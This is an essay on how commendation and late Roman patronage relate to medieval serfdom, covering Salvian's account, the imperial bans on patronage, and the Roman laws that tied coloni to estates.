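# Commendation and the rise of serfdom: how protection was traded for freedom

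## Free farmers, lords and serfs in Europe, 300 to 1200

Commendation was the act by which a free person in early medieval Europe placed himself under a lord's protection and took on a duty of service in return. The lord might be a landowner, a royal official, a bishop or a monastery. Late Roman farmers had made a similar exchange, which historians call patronage (Latin *patrocinium*), in which a powerful man protected a farmer or a whole village in return for payment or land. Serfdom was the condition of a peasant bound by birth to a lord or an estate. It was common in western Europe by 1200, and some serfs had free ancestors who had asked a lord for protection. Historians still dispute how many serfs had such ancestors and whether these requests for protection led to serfdom.

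### What each status allowed

A free farmer was free in law, and land he held with no lord above him was an allod. A slave was another person's property. A colonus (plural coloni) was a tenant farmer. *Duties and Rights of Landowners and Tenants in a Late Roman Law* (Gebara da Silva, 2021) explains that contract and local custom governed tenancy for the first two centuries of the empire, and that emperors seldom ruled on it. Later emperors tied some tenants to the estates where officials had registered them, a legal condition historians call the colonate. *The colonate in the Later Roman Empire* (Sirks, 2022) describes the core of this condition as the estate owner's power to recall people and impose services on them. A serf also lacked the right to leave, but he normally kept a holding and a family, and he owed dues and labour for them.

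The information on slaves and coloni in the comparison below comes mainly from Schermaier (2025), in *Terms of Dependency in Post-Roman Law Codes*. The last column gives common practice, which varied a good deal by region.

| | Free farmer | Slave in late Roman law | Registered colonus | Serf around 1200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | Yes | No | No | Only with the lord's consent |
| Marry | Yes | A tolerated union, without the force of marriage | Yes, another colonus or a free woman | Yes, but the lord could forbid or charge for a match outside his own people |
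| Sue | Yes, in public courts | No | In principle, as a free person | Commonly against others, seldom against his lord |
| Own | Yes, land included | Only a fund that the owner allowed him | Yes, his crops and even land | Goods and a holding, subject to dues |
| Bequeath | Yes | No | In principle, what he owned | Heirs usually kept the holding, and the lord took a share |
| Change hands by sale | No | Yes, singly | Only together with the land | Usually with the holding, in some regions without it |

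In practice these categories overlapped. By the fifth century Roman emperors had forbidden owners to kill their slaves deliberately or to split slave families by sale, while runaway coloni were punished like slaves. Schermaier concludes that the two conditions had become more alike, as slaves gained protections and coloni lost freedom. The kingdoms that replaced Roman rule differed in how they treated slaves. In seventh-century Visigothic Spain a slave could bring a lawsuit, mostly over injuries. Among the Franks, a man who killed someone else's slave owed the owner the slave's value and a fine of 35 solidi (gold coins), the same fine as for stealing an ox or a horse. The fine for killing a free Frank was 200 solidi.

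Serfdom is even harder to define. The French historian Marc Bloch identified serfs by three burdens: chevage, a regular payment owed per head; the ban on formariage, or marriage outside the lord's people; and mainmorte, the lord's claim on a dead serf's goods. Bonnassie (1990), in *Marc Bloch, historian of servitude*, recounts how the legal historian Leo Verriest attacked this test in 1946 because many villagers whom the documents treat as free bore the same burdens. Verriest was right about the villagers, but in 1252 the archbishop of Sens, testifying about the men of Orly near Paris, took the marriage ban and mainmorte as enough to show bondage, so contemporaries drew the line in more than one place. Thirteenth-century English lawyers defined the villein, their term for an unfree tenant, as free towards everyone except his lord. Being born into the tie to a lord and having no right to leave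 it are more consistent signs of serfdom than any particular payment.

### One Latin word for two conditions

"Serf" comes from *servus*, which meant a slave in classical Latin. Scribes went on using *servus* and a few related words for all unfree people, which, as Rio (2012) points out in *Self-sale and Voluntary Entry into Unfreedom, 300–1100*, leaves the difference between slave and serf entirely to interpretation. Modern textbooks firmly distinguish the two, and Butler (2019), in *How to tell a Serf from a Slave in Medieval England*, calls equating them a bold move. Raftis (1955), in *The Trends Toward Serfdom in Mediaeval England*, describes the serf as a legal person and the Anglo-Saxon slave as a chattel who, as late as the tenth century, risked stoning or hanging for running away. This distinction holds up well enough at the two ends of the period, but the change from slavery to serfdom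 is hard to date because the word stayed the same.

Visigothic lawmakers wrote constantly of *servi* but never of coloni, from which the historian Hermann Nehlsen inferred that coloni had sunk to the level of slaves. Schermaier thinks it more likely that the Visigoths grouped all half-free people under the term *servi*, while the Franks may have kept *servus* for people of the lowest status. If so, the *servi* of the two kingdoms were different groups of people, and comparing them can be misleading.

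The word *servus* could also disappear from documents while the people it described remained. In southern France it dropped out of the charters by the early eleventh century, but people still used its descendant *sers* in speech. Bonnassie cites the troubadour Peire Vidal, who used it to insult the king of France. Around the time *servus* left the southern charters, Bishop Adalbero of Laon divided society into those who pray, those who fight and those who work, and called the whole third group *servi*.

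Scholars give widely different dates for the change from slavery to serfdom, and they even disagree about which date Bloch favoured. According to Rio, he placed it by the ninth century, while Bonnassie reads him as placing it firmly in the tenth and eleventh. A later school, inspired by the historian Georges Duby, puts it around the year 1000, which remains in dispute. In *Professor Alice Rio*, a summary of her research, Rio now rejects this framing altogether. She argues that early medieval people put unfree status to many new uses, only some of which led towards serfdom. If she is right, scholars have been wrong to look for a single moment when slaves turned into serfs.

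### Two kinds of commendation

Commendation poses a similar problem. In the fifth-century Visigothic code, the Latin word *commendatio* covers leaving goods with somebody for safekeeping. People of very different social levels came to use it for entrusting themselves to somebody.

A poor farmer who commended himself wanted food, clothing or safety and could offer little except his labour. A warrior who commended himself became a vassal, a free man who owed his lord loyalty and usually military service, and who received support in return, often land. He knelt and placed his joined hands between the lord's. According to the Frankish royal annals, Duke Tassilo of Bavaria commended himself by his hands to King Pippin at Compiègne in 757 and swore oaths on the relics of saints. He remained a duke. In a passage of *Feudal Society* that michaelgheller quotes in *Marc Bloch on the Feudal Society*,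 Bloch described dependence among warriors as a contract that two living men entered freely, face to face, and he traced its moral value to that meeting. He thought that inheritance and grants of land spoiled the arrangement fairly early. Still, a vassal's son who took his father's place knelt as a free man, while a poor dependant's son might have no choice about becoming a dependant himself.

The line between the duke's case and the destitute farmer's is blurred. A man named Vuldarrich handed himself over "into service" to the church of Freising in Bavaria and got land in return for serving faithfully. The historian Carl Hammer read this as early vassalage because of the word "faithfully". Rio answers that lords expected fidelity from every servant, free or unfree, and that unfree men received land too. She also points to an agreement from Tours in which a man gives himself to a lord "as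 a free man", but on terms otherwise much like those of a self-sale. In a self-sale, a free person became unfree, either for a price or as a gift of himself. On this reading, free status was one of the things people bargained over, and those who kept it had bargained from a stronger position.

### From Roman taxes to castle lords

Devroey and Nissen, in *Early Middle Ages 500‒1000*, estimate that the Roman land tax took about 30 per cent of farm income in the fourth century, and that much of it went to an army of more than 600,000 men. They suggest levies of perhaps ten per cent among the peoples beyond the northern frontier. During the fifth century imperial government in the west gave way to the kingdoms of the Visigoths in Spain and southern Gaul, the Ostrogoths in Italy and the Franks in northern Gaul. The land tax survived the end of imperial rule, longest south of the Loire, but had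 gone by the start of the seventh century. After that, patrons who had protected people from the tax collector had less to offer them.

The Frankish king Clovis, who died in 511, brought most of Gaul under one dynasty. Pippin replaced that dynasty in 751, and his son Charlemagne became emperor in 800. Pippin's family, the Carolingians, expected free men to attend courts and serve in the army, and issued written orders about both duties. The great abbeys began to survey their estates in detail under Carolingian rule. Charlemagne's grandsons divided the empire in 843, and it broke apart permanently in 888.

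In the tenth and eleventh centuries, castle holders took over powers from kings and their officials, above all the ban, the right to command and punish the people of a district. Bonnassie describes these lords imposing new dues on villagers who had recently been free. By about 1050 in the Auvergne, and by 1060 to 1080 in Catalonia, lords were giving away or selling peasants along with the dues they owed. Bonnassie regards this as a sudden upheaval, but others see a much slower change. The legal definition of serfdom came later. The review *Rio, Slavery After Rome, 500–1100* reports that Rio places the final institutional steps in the twelfth century, when landlords were adapting to new economic needs and specialists in secular and church law were changing what unfreedom meant.

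### The textbook account

In the familiar account, serfdom began as a bargain. Public order broke down when Roman rule ended and again when the Carolingian empire broke up. Small farmers who could not defend themselves gave up their freedom in exchange for protection by the powerful, and their children were unfree too.

This plausible story combines several claims, and any of them could be false even if the others are true. If disorder drove people to lords, agreements should cluster in the most disorderly decades. If commendation produced serfs, the serfs of 1200 should descend largely from free people who had made such agreements, rather than from slaves or from neighbours whom a lord had coerced. And if people were giving up freedom for protection, lords should have provided at least some protection.

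Rio has already weakened the first of these by arguing that people sold themselves throughout the period, and that the two apparent peaks, in the fifth and eleventh centuries, come from the kind of writing that happens to survive from each. Much therefore depends on what we can infer from the surviving documents.

### What the sources can show

Laws record the rules that rulers wanted people to know. They are weak evidence of what people did, and sometimes weak evidence even of conditions when they were issued. The Roman law book that the Visigothic king Alaric II issued around 506 for his Roman subjects is largely a compilation of older imperial texts, though its compilers added explanations for most of them. Schermaier, Winnebeck and Becher (2025), in *Norms of Dependency in Late Antique and Early Medieval Societies*, warn in general that the same Roman legal term need not refer to the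 same social condition. Laws can still show what lawmakers expected to happen. Under Bavarian law a free man, however poor, was not to lose his freedom or his inheritance unless he chose to hand them over. Evidently some men did choose to, though the clause does not show how many, and the lawmakers thought it worth ruling out other ways of losing them.

Sermons and moral tracts, especially the fifth-century priest Salvian's attack on the rich, have shaped the textbook account more than any other source. Victor of Vita similarly described a famine in Vandal Africa in which people tried to sell themselves into permanent servitude and found no buyers. Gregory of Tours told of poor people selling themselves in the famine of 585, alongside accounts of portents, murders and a rebellion. Rio reads these scenes as charges of bad government, in which the enslavement of the innocent showed how far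 the powerful had failed. The scenes prove that contemporaries knew of self-sale and found it shocking, but not that it was becoming more common.

Model documents (Latin *formulae*), which scribes copied to draw up agreements, come much closer to daily business. Collections survive from the sixth to the tenth century. Scribes had little reason to keep a template for a deal that nobody made, but the templates mostly lack names, places and outcomes, and the reasons they give may be conventional. Two in a collection from Sens open with the same plea, that a free person is in danger of starving. In one, he borrows money against his labour, with no mention of unfreedom, and in the other he sells himself outright. Rio suspects that the plea flattered the lord by making his purchase look like charity, and made the deal harder for relatives to challenge.

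Charters deal with real people, but very few self-sales survive from before the eleventh century. The Book of Serfs of Marmoutier, an abbey at Tours, then records 65 cases of people giving themselves to the monks. The number jumps because the monastery had started to keep better records. Churches preserved most of the surviving charters, so agreements with lay lords are badly under-represented. Charters can also contain mistakes. At Lucca in Italy, a scribe wrote that a man was giving himself to a church along with his property, when the man had meant to give only the property. The scribe had to draw up a replacement and explained the error on the back.

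Estate surveys, or polyptychs, are the nearest thing to a census. Between 823 and 828 the abbot of Saint-Germain-des-Prés in Paris had a survey made of his monastery's lands, listing the tenants' names, legal status and dues. Devroey, in *Recording social and legal conditions in early medieval rural society*, stresses that lords made such lists to control people as well as to count them. The Paris surveyors gave little attention to residents who did not belong to the abbey, so some married tenants appear to be single. Most surveys in the Frankish lands also leave out the household slaves whom the lord fed.

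Surveys record a family's status but explain how the family acquired it only where someone objected. At Courtisols in Champagne, in May 847, several families claimed to be freeborn. The archbishop of Reims's envoys presided over a local court, which traced the families' descent and found that a lord had bought their grandmothers. The court returned them to the service they had stopped performing, and the surveyors listed them separately as people newly brought back under control. Only the freeborn could testify, and free men of the village gave the evidence about the purchase.

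## Why late Roman farmers sought patrons and what they paid

The fullest account of patronage in the western provinces is in Salvian's *On the Government of God*, a tract of the 440s that Eva Sanford translated into English in 1930. Salvian, a priest at Marseilles, thought God had let barbarians take so much of a Christian empire because the Romans deserved to be defeated. In the fifth book he describes how the rich of Gaul treated their poorer neighbours.

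### Who carried the tax

The government relied on the leading men of each town to collect what the district owed. According to Salvian, these men voted freely for extra levies whenever envoys arrived from the emperor's highest officials, because they passed the cost on to small taxpayers. When the government reduced a town's taxes, the leading men divided the reduction among themselves. The poor paid without knowing what the money was for. They learned the sums only when the rich fell out and one rich man complained that the others had decided without him.

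Emperors had been complaining of similar abuses for more than a century. In a law of 313, Constantine accused city tax receivers of colluding with powerful men to shift most of the tax burden onto people of lower rank (translated in Scott 1932, *The Enactments of Justinian*).

A free farmer paid tax but no rent. Jones (1964), in *The Later Roman Empire 284-602*, gives several reasons why this advantage over a tenant was smaller than it looks. Heirs divided a family's land in each generation, whereas a landlord kept his leased farms large enough to work. On an early fourth-century register from Theadelphia, a village in Egypt, one farmer held more than 50 arurae (over 30 acres) and two others held less than two arurae. Large landowners could also delay paying their taxes until the government cancelled old debts. Churches, many palace officials and, from 409, the highest rank of senators paid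 none of the extra levies.

Jones thinks that sudden misfortune ruined more small farmers than the regular tax did. After a run of bad harvests or the loss of his oxen, a man living from hand to mouth had to borrow, sell or leave. A papyrus of 332 describes such a case at Theadelphia, where villages upstream had been taking the canal water for several years. Most of the 25 men on the village's books had gone. The three who remained, who owned the largest holdings, went looking for the others and found some working for big landowners nearby. Borrowing was also risky. In the sixth century Justinian capped the interest on loans to small farmers in parts of the Balkans, where the lenders were mainly officials. Jones suspects that tax collectors there had been turning unpaid tax into private debts to themselves.

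### The bargain in Gaul

Salvian writes that the poor taxpayers of Gaul did not all go and live among the Goths, whose rule he considered milder, because they could not take their fields, houses and households with them. Their only option, he says, was to place themselves under the protection of a powerful man. He would have praised the patrons if they had acted out of kindness, but they made a farmer hand over most of his property before they helped him.

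The farmer seems to have stayed on his land. Jones understands the arrangement to mean that the patron protected him from the tax collector and took ownership of the land when he died. The farmer's sons therefore lost the land in return for protection their father had enjoyed. Salvian called this a new sort of sale, in which the seller, the patron, gives nothing and the buyer, the farmer, loses all he had.

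A family could also lose its land and still owe the tax on it. Salvian says that the sons had no claim to the farm but still owed its tax, because nobody had cancelled the assessment. A law of 319, cited in Sanford's notes to Salvian, suggests how this could happen. In it the emperor recognised that some men were taking advantage of other people's temporary need to acquire the best farms, on terms that freed the new owners from the tax and its arrears. Jones offers a different explanation. Once the patron securely owned the land, he stopped shielding the sons, who were now his tenants, because he did not want to quarrel with the government more than he had to. Even so, Jones thinks, a powerful man's tenants would have escaped many of the extra demands, so the sons probably gained something.

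Some farmers who had lost their land or fled the tax collector asked for a place on a rich man's estate as coloni. Salvian compares them to people who run to a fort when an enemy approaches. They gave up their standing as well as their property, and late Roman law could then tie them to the estate. In his harshest passage, Salvian says the owners took in these free-born people as outsiders, came to count them as their own property and turned them into slaves, as the witch Circe turned men into beasts.

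### Flight and revolt

Salvian names two other ways out, one of which was to cross into Gothic territory, where people preferred to "live as free men, though in seeming captivity". He claimed that the Romans already living under the Goths all prayed never to return to Roman rule. Sanford's notes cite two writers who partly support him. Paulinus of Pella, a landowner in Gaul, regretted that no Goth had lodged in his house, because some Goths had protected their hosts when the others plundered the district as they left. Priscus, on an embassy to Attila the Hun in 448, met a Greek who had once been a Roman subject. The man complained of harsh taxes and of courts where nobody got a hearing without paying the judge. Priscus wrote the scene as a debate in which he defended Roman law, so it may owe as much to literary convention as to what the man said.

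The other way out was to join the Bagaudae, rebels in Gaul and Spain. They first rose in 283 or 284. The emperor Maximian put down that revolt, but bands of them kept plundering, and by Salvian's day they were again a serious military force. Salvian blames Roman officials for driving them to rebel, and says that many poor men wanted to join them but were too weak.

Farmers could flee or revolt, but they would have to abandon their farms or risk their lives. A patron let the family stay where it was, at least for a generation. This helps explain why patrons in Gaul could demand so much, since the farmers could not move their main asset, the land, and had few other offers for it.

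### Villages that paid soldiers

Farmers in Syria got protection on better terms. Libanius, a teacher of rhetoric at Antioch who owned land nearby, complained about this to the emperor in his Oration 47. Price's *The Role of Military Men in Syria and Egypt* dates the speech to between 388 and 392.

Libanius first describes large villages of free farmers where the army had stationed troops. The villagers gave the soldiers wheat, barley, fruit and gold. When town councillors came from Antioch to collect the tax, the villagers refused to pay. The collectors threatened them with the governor and then tried to seize goods, and the villagers threw stones at them. The collectors went home with blood on their clothes, and nobody in the city would take up their case because of the patron's power. Libanius adds that villages protected by soldiers attacked their neighbours, diverted their water and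 fouled their wells.

Jones thought the patron was the province's military commander, whom the villagers bribed to send troops. Price thinks the patron was the officer in charge of the local detachment, who could call on the army's commander-in-chief in the East when a dispute reached Antioch.

Tenants used soldiers against their landlords too, and this was Libanius's real grievance. Some Jewish tenants, whose families had worked his land for four generations, began to insist on setting their own terms, and he took them to court. The judge had them locked up. They or their supporters then brought corn and fodder to the general, who put private pressure on the judge. The judge stalled and then ruled for the tenants, swearing that he had been impartial.

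Libanius says tenants wanted soldiers as patrons so they could do wrong and get away with it. Price finds it more likely that they needed a patron for ordinary business and that rich townsmen thought village affairs beneath them. Libanius supplies another motive in a different speech, where he admits that some landlords treated their tenants as slaves and needed only a few words to have an official drag them to prison in fetters.

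The villagers in these stories did not hand over their farms but paid in produce and coin, apparently at no fixed rate. Price links these better terms to the prosperity of the Syrian countryside and the patrons' interest in keeping their villages productive. Jones points to the kind of patron involved, since an officer held his post only temporarily and the tie had little chance to become permanent. But many officers were also landowners, and some farmers turned to large landowners and churches. With patrons like these, the yearly payment tended to become a rent, until a deed of gift, sale or lease made the patron the owner. An eastern village could in this way end up in the same position as Salvian's farmers.

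Price objects to treating patronage as a loss of liberty. A farmer without a patron had no real security, and a good patron lent money, settled quarrels and got tax assessments reduced. When tax collectors in a village near the Syrian town of Cyrrhus were flogging people who could not pay, a hermit named Abraam borrowed the money from friends, and the villagers made him their patron. On this view, the problem was a shortage of good patrons, which let the effective ones charge heavily. Libanius attacks one of them, whom he calls Mixidemus. Mixidemus would buy a small plot in a village and then threaten to ruin everyone else there. He took large gifts of produce in every season and had his clients' wives serve in his household, but he also did what his clients asked as soon as a letter came in from the fields.

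A patron's success hurt people outside the arrangement. In an Egyptian papyrus of the early fourth century, three landowners persuaded the village secretary to load heavy public duties onto a fourth, while they and thirteen people under their protection escaped almost entirely. Price notes that when a patron lightened one village's taxes, unprotected villages had to pay the difference. This gave those villages more reason to look for patrons themselves.

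### The imperial bans

Emperors objected to patronage because it deprived them of taxes and public services. Vasilief, in *A History of the Byzantine Empire*, describes the patrons as a sort of intermediary between the state and the people it taxed. Most of the surviving bans are in two collections of imperial law, the Theodosian Code of 438 and Justinian's Code of the sixth century. Under the heading "On the patronage of villages", the Theodosian Code includes a law of 368 against people who gave up ownership of their land in return for protection, at the treasury's expense. Another law under the same heading set very heavy fines. The patrons named in the laws of this period include generals, governors and even town councillors.

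In 415, after an investigation by three commissioners, the government tried to settle the matter of patronage in Egypt. Patrons who had taken on clients since 397 were to stand trial. Older arrangements could continue, and the churches of Constantinople and Alexandria kept the villages under their protection, provided that the villagers paid their taxes and performed their public duties. The emperor Marcian (450–457) annulled patronage agreements made after 437 in Thrace and after 441 in Egypt and most of the rest of the East.

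The emperor Leo repeated Marcian's ban in 468. His law, in Scott's translation, covered patronage under any disguise, whether gift, sale or lease. A noble patron owed a fine of 100 pounds of gold, and a patron of moderate means lost everything he had. A notary who knowingly drew up the document lost his property, and the farmer lost his land. The penalty was comparatively light for the richest nobles, since on Jones's figures 100 pounds of gold was about a third of what one great Egyptian family, the Apions, drew each year in the sixth century from their estates around the city of Oxyrhynchus. A companion law allowed landowners in certain villages to sell only to registered inhabitants of the same village.

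An emperor might ban patronage because an influential group had petitioned him, so the number of bans does not by itself prove that patronage was everywhere or that the laws were useless. Libanius's speech is one such petition, asking the emperor to enforce an existing law against military patronage. Price could not find that law in either Code, so the surviving list is incomplete. He takes the law as a sign that the practice was fairly common, but also that town councillors had enough influence at court to get laws passed in their own interest.

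The exemptions are better evidence than the repetition of the bans. The government let every Egyptian arrangement more than 18 years old stand, so it must have known of a good number and doubted that it could undo them. Jones doubts that the bans had much effect on newer agreements either, since both parties kept quiet and an official could hardly tell patronage from a genuine sale. One sixth-century Egyptian village asked the empress to be its patron against the tax collectors. Vasilief notes that in 922 the emperor Romanus Lecapenus still listed patronage among the ways the rich oppressed the poor. There is little about oppression in the earlier laws, and Leo punished the farmers as partners in a fraud.

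No ban on patronage survives from the western provinces. Jones suggests that the great landowners who profited from patronage were gaining control of the western government and tolerated the practice. He may well be right, but this is an argument from silence, and no surviving western law confirms Salvian's account.

### Salvian as a witness

*Salvian, the ideal Christian community and the fate of the poor* (2006) notes that scholars long relied on Salvian to confirm that the empire was in unstoppable decline. But he was writing about sin, and his argument required Romans to look worse than barbarians.

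Rio argues that Salvian was not mainly concerned with the rural poor. He uses *pauperes*, "the poor", for anyone the Roman state had wronged. Some of the *pauperes* who go over to the Goths or the Bagaudae are well born and well educated, and at one point he counts himself among them. Rio follows the historian Van Dam in seeing these people as local notables who had lost out to the office-holders. She thinks Salvian mixed peasants in with them to make the notables' complaints sound graver, and used the loss of legal freedom as an image for the loss of political influence. She also doubts that anyone really drove farmers off their land.

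This criticism damages some chapters more than others. Salvian mentions birth and education when he writes about flight and revolt, so he is a poor witness to how many ordinary farmers took either course. The people in his patronage passage, however, have small fields and shops. Sanford took Salvian's constant diminutives, such as *agelli* ("little fields"), as a sign that he meant small farmers. The diminutives are weaker evidence than they seem, because Augustine used the same word for land that one of his deacons owned with a brother. Townsmen of some standing also looked for patrons. A law of 395, in the Theodosian Code's section on town councillors, describes many people as hiding "under the shadow of the powerful" to avoid their dues. Salvian may have mixed the ranks for effect, but people of both ranks were seeking protection.

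Salvian's outline of the exchange is still credible, because other evidence supports most of its steps. Constantine's law of 313 confirms that powerful men pushed taxes downwards, and the laws of 368 and 468 confirm that farmers gave up land for protection. These laws do not describe Gaul in the 440s, so they make his account plausible but do not prove it. Salvian also admits that the fathers received some help for a time, although this weakens his case. He would have gained little by inventing the arrangement, because his readers in Gaul could see the local patrons for themselves.

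The evidence that the sons were evicted and the coloni enslaved is much weaker. Jones calls the story of the sons "rather overdrawn" and thinks that they stayed on the land as tenants. Salvian illustrates the enslavement with the myth of Circe but gives no actual case. He calls the people who became coloni *consultiores*, which, as Rio points out, can mean that they knew the law better than their neighbours did. Such people might have been less desperate than he suggests and chosen a tenancy as the best terms they could get.

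Salvian also gives no numbers. Jones observes that if free farmers in Gaul were still surrendering their land in the 440s, a substantial number must still have had land to surrender. Even a rough measurement is possible only for Egypt. In the early fourth century, landlords living in towns owned about a sixth of the territory of Hermopolis, and villagers owned the rest. By the sixth century, the Apion family alone held two-fifths of the combined territories of Oxyrhynchus and neighbouring Cynopolis. Yet free farmers in the village of Aphrodito kept their rights until the Arab conquest, including the right to collect their own taxes and deliver them directly to the governor.

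## How Roman law tied tenants to estates

Salvian described free farmers who gave up their land and settled as coloni on a rich man's estate. These farmers came under laws that emperors had been adding to for more than a century. The emperors' main concern was tax. Besides the land tax, the government charged country people a poll tax, which it could not easily collect from someone who had moved. Each taxpayer therefore had a fixed tax residence, his *origo*. For a registered colonus, as Gebara da Silva explains, this was the estate where he worked, so the emperors did not let him leave it.

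### Registration and recall

Most coloni were born into that status, but a free person could also agree to become one. In a review of *The Colonate in the Roman Empire* by the legal historian Boudewijn Sirks, Battistella (2025) accepts Sirks's view that this agreement was private and voluntary. The evidence is a ruling by Justinian that a man's own admission or a private document could not prove him a colonus without further proof, such as an entry in the public records. Justinian would probably not have ruled on such documents unless people were signing them. By his time, the state imposed the status on only one group, able-bodied beggars whom no landowner claimed as runaways.

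After the agreement, the landowner listed the tenant in his estate's tax declaration and became liable for the tenant's tax. In a law that Scott dates to 366, the emperors Valentinian and Valens required landowners or their agents to pay what their coloni owed, but those who owned even a little land and were registered under their own names paid the collector themselves. Battistella stresses that the landowner was a guarantor, not an official tax collector, even if in practice he did a collector's work.

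Landowners needed some control over the tenants they guaranteed, and the emperors gave them the power to fetch back tenants (coloni) who left. The oldest surviving general law on this is Constantine's of 332 (Theodosian Code 5.17.1). Anyone found with another man's colonus had to return him to his place of origin and pay the colonus's poll tax for the time he had kept him. Coloni who were planning to run away could be chained, so that they would do the work of free men under the punishment of slaves. Battistella notes that Sirks sometimes reads this penalty as enslavement and sometimes as chaining "as if slaves". On the second reading, which fits the wording better, a chained colonus was still legally free.

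Later emperors added to the penalties. Arcadius and Honorius imposed a fine of 12 pounds of gold on anyone who harboured a runaway, and made him hand over a slave as well as the runaway. They advised landowners to take in strangers only if they were sure the strangers were free-born. An earlier law had been gentler with deceived hosts. If a runaway had passed himself off as free and worked for wages or a share of the crop, the runaway, rather than the host, owed the missing tax.

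The law set some limits on landowners' power over coloni. Landowners could not sell coloni without their land, but some evaded this ban by selling a small plot together with the workers of a whole estate. The emperors then ruled that a buyer of part of an estate could take only the same proportion of its workers. Constantine let coloni go to court if a landowner demanded more than the customary rent. Arcadius and Honorius kept this right but barred almost every other civil suit against the landowner, reasoning that people who could be sold along with their land were to some extent in servitude.

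When Theodosius I abolished the poll tax throughout Thrace in 393, he removed the original reason for keeping tenants in place, but he still ordered them to stay. In the translation that Gebara da Silva uses, they might seem free-born but were to count as "slaves of the land". He gave the landowner both the duty to protect them and the right to keep them, which the same translation renders as "the solicitude of a patron and the power of an owner".

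### Inheriting the condition

Sirks (2024) explains in *The colonate in the west of Europe after ca. 500 AD* that a registered colonus was a free man under another's authority, much as a Roman son was under his father's. If he married a woman who was under nobody's authority, the marriage was valid but unequal, so the children took their mother's status. They would have been free to leave, and the estate would have lost its next generation of workers.

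To prevent this, emperors borrowed an old decree of the Senate under which a free woman who refused to leave another person's slave became a slave herself, as did her children. When emperors applied the decree to coloni, the children of a colonus and a free woman took their father's condition. The children of a female colonus already took hers, so a child with one bound parent of either sex was now bound.

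Justinian abolished the decree in the east between 531 and 534. Children of free mothers were then free, although he let a landowner separate a free woman from her tenant husband and punish the husband moderately. If a son had lived elsewhere for 30 or 40 years while his father worked the holding, the landowner could still call him back when the father died or grew too weak. Justinian argued that the son had never really been absent, because a part of his body had stayed on the land in the form of his relatives.

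### Thirty years on an estate

Roman law barred many claims after a fixed time, and in 419 the western government set such limits on claims to coloni who had left their estates, thirty years for men and twenty for women. In 451 Valentinian III ruled that when the old landowner's claim expired after thirty years, the runaway did not become free but belonged to the landowner with whom he had spent that time. Valentinian also made rules for runaways who kept moving to avoid being bound in this way. Battistella doubts that the law was easy to apply, since the new landowner seldom knew when the flight had begun and might not know that his worker was a runaway.

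In the same law Valentinian dealt with poor strangers who came to an estate looking for food, clothing and shelter. According to Sirks, they offered their services, took up with women of the coloni and later left. From 451, a free man who wanted to marry such a woman had to declare in the town's records that he lived on the estate, and he could not move away afterwards, though he kept his status as freeborn. These strangers wanted much the same things as the poor people who later commended themselves to lords, but the emperor, who wanted to stop the estate losing workers, took away their right to leave when they married, not when they accepted food and shelter.

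The eastern emperor Anastasius (491–518) made a different thirty-year rule, whose meaning is disputed. He distinguished registered coloni, whose goods belonged to their landowner, from farmers who after thirty years held their land as free tenants with goods of their own. The second group still had to cultivate the land and pay the tax. Sirks thinks they were registered coloni who, after thirty years' service, were free of the landowner's personal authority but still bound to the land. Battistella suspects that they were ordinary workers. Landowners in Illyricum, in the Balkans, may have been imitating Valentinian's law by claiming long-serving workers as runaway coloni, and Anastasius may have offered a compromise in which the workers remained free but could not leave the land.

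So thirty years on an estate either improved a bound man's position or took away a free man's right to leave. Battistella points out that Justinian, in a later law on the same rule, says these people *remain* free rather than become free, which favours the second reading. Justinian also extended the tie to their children, including those who had not been on the land for thirty years themselves. Under Justinian, registered coloni gained nothing from the passage of time. He ruled that a registered colonus who hid from his landowner had stolen himself, like a runaway slave.

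### A loan repaid in labour

Sirks traces the colonate to a contract called paramone, used in Egypt by the first century. A farmer who had lost a harvest needed credit for seed, food or tax. If he owned land he could pledge it, but a tenant or labourer had little to pledge except his own work. Under a paramone he promised to be available whenever his creditor called, and his labour replaced interest and sometimes repayment too. He had to live on or near the creditor's estate. Sirks finds such arrangements in the Heroninos archive, the papers of an Egyptian estate from 249 to 268.

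According to Sirks, Diocletian's tax reforms at the end of the third century turned this private debt into a public status. If the credit covered the farmer's poll tax, the landowner could add him to the estate's census return, and the tax office could then claim first from the landowner. The census also recorded property and authority, so once a farmer was listed, the landowner's power over him no longer rested only on their contract, and he needed a formal release to escape it. Sirks thinks the farmer also benefited, because the authorities would not pursue him for the tax and he could buy food and goods on the estate's account.

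If Sirks is right, the colonate and commendation started from similar bargains, in which a person in need gave up control of his labour to someone richer, and the state then made the colonate bargain permanent and heritable. There is good evidence for the contract, but the account of how it became a legal status is a reconstruction. Battistella finds it plausible that Diocletian's reforms laid the foundation but doubts that the contracts passed into public law all at once. Two texts from about 293 concern a colonus under a landowner's authority who disposed of his goods, but neither shows that he was a *registered* colonus. Emperors may have moved the terms of these contracts into public law one dispute at a time.

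Sirks's decision to start from Justinian's Code of 534 and work backwards also affects his result. He uses this method because the codes are edited collections whose wording may differ from that of the original laws. A second review, *The colonate in the Roman Empire* (2025) in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*, welcomes this approach because Constantine's law of 332 means little without the surrounding rules. However, Sirks may read the finished institution into earlier periods when only parts of it existed. He also assumes that the compilers of the Theodosian Code left out obsolete laws, but Battistella notes that other historians disagree.

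Oliver Schipp gives tax less weight in *Der Kolonat in Spätantike und Frühmittelalter*. He argues that from the early fourth century coloni were restricted in their movement because of their place of origin, and that the tax register at most helped officials enforce the restriction. His view fits places like Thrace better, where coloni remained tied to the land after the poll tax ended.

### Did the laws describe a single class?

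Other historians doubt that there was a single institution to explain. In 1982 Jean-Michel Carrié asked whether the colonate was a myth created by modern historians. He argued that the emperors' scattered rulings settled who owed tax and where, and that scholars had joined them into one system of bondage. Grey (2010), in *Contextualizing Colonatus*, makes a related argument from the vocabulary of the laws. He holds that the emperors did not use the word *colonatus* for what historians call the colonate, and that the coloni of the laws were not a distinct group under a defined set of restrictions.

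The way the laws survive gives this view some support. Gebara da Silva notes that many began as answers to a governor or a petitioner, and that the compilers who later arranged them could make them look more systematic than they had been. Many of the laws on coloni come from the fifth book of the Theodosian Code, which is badly damaged. Scholars often fill its gaps from Justinian's Code, which is a century later, and Hoffman objects to this in *Augustine's Letter 20*. He also uses a letter of Augustine's as evidence that coloni at Fussala, in North Africa, could still move.

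The rules also differed by region. One emperor extended the ban on leaving to Palestine, where it had not applied before. Sirks cites a law of 399 as evidence that landowners registered coloni in this way only in certain provinces, and he accepts that free tenants, hired workers and slaves farmed alongside them. He also warns against using the volume of legislation to judge how many coloni there were, since the Romans wrote many rules about guardians for the insane and nobody concludes from them that much of the population was insane.

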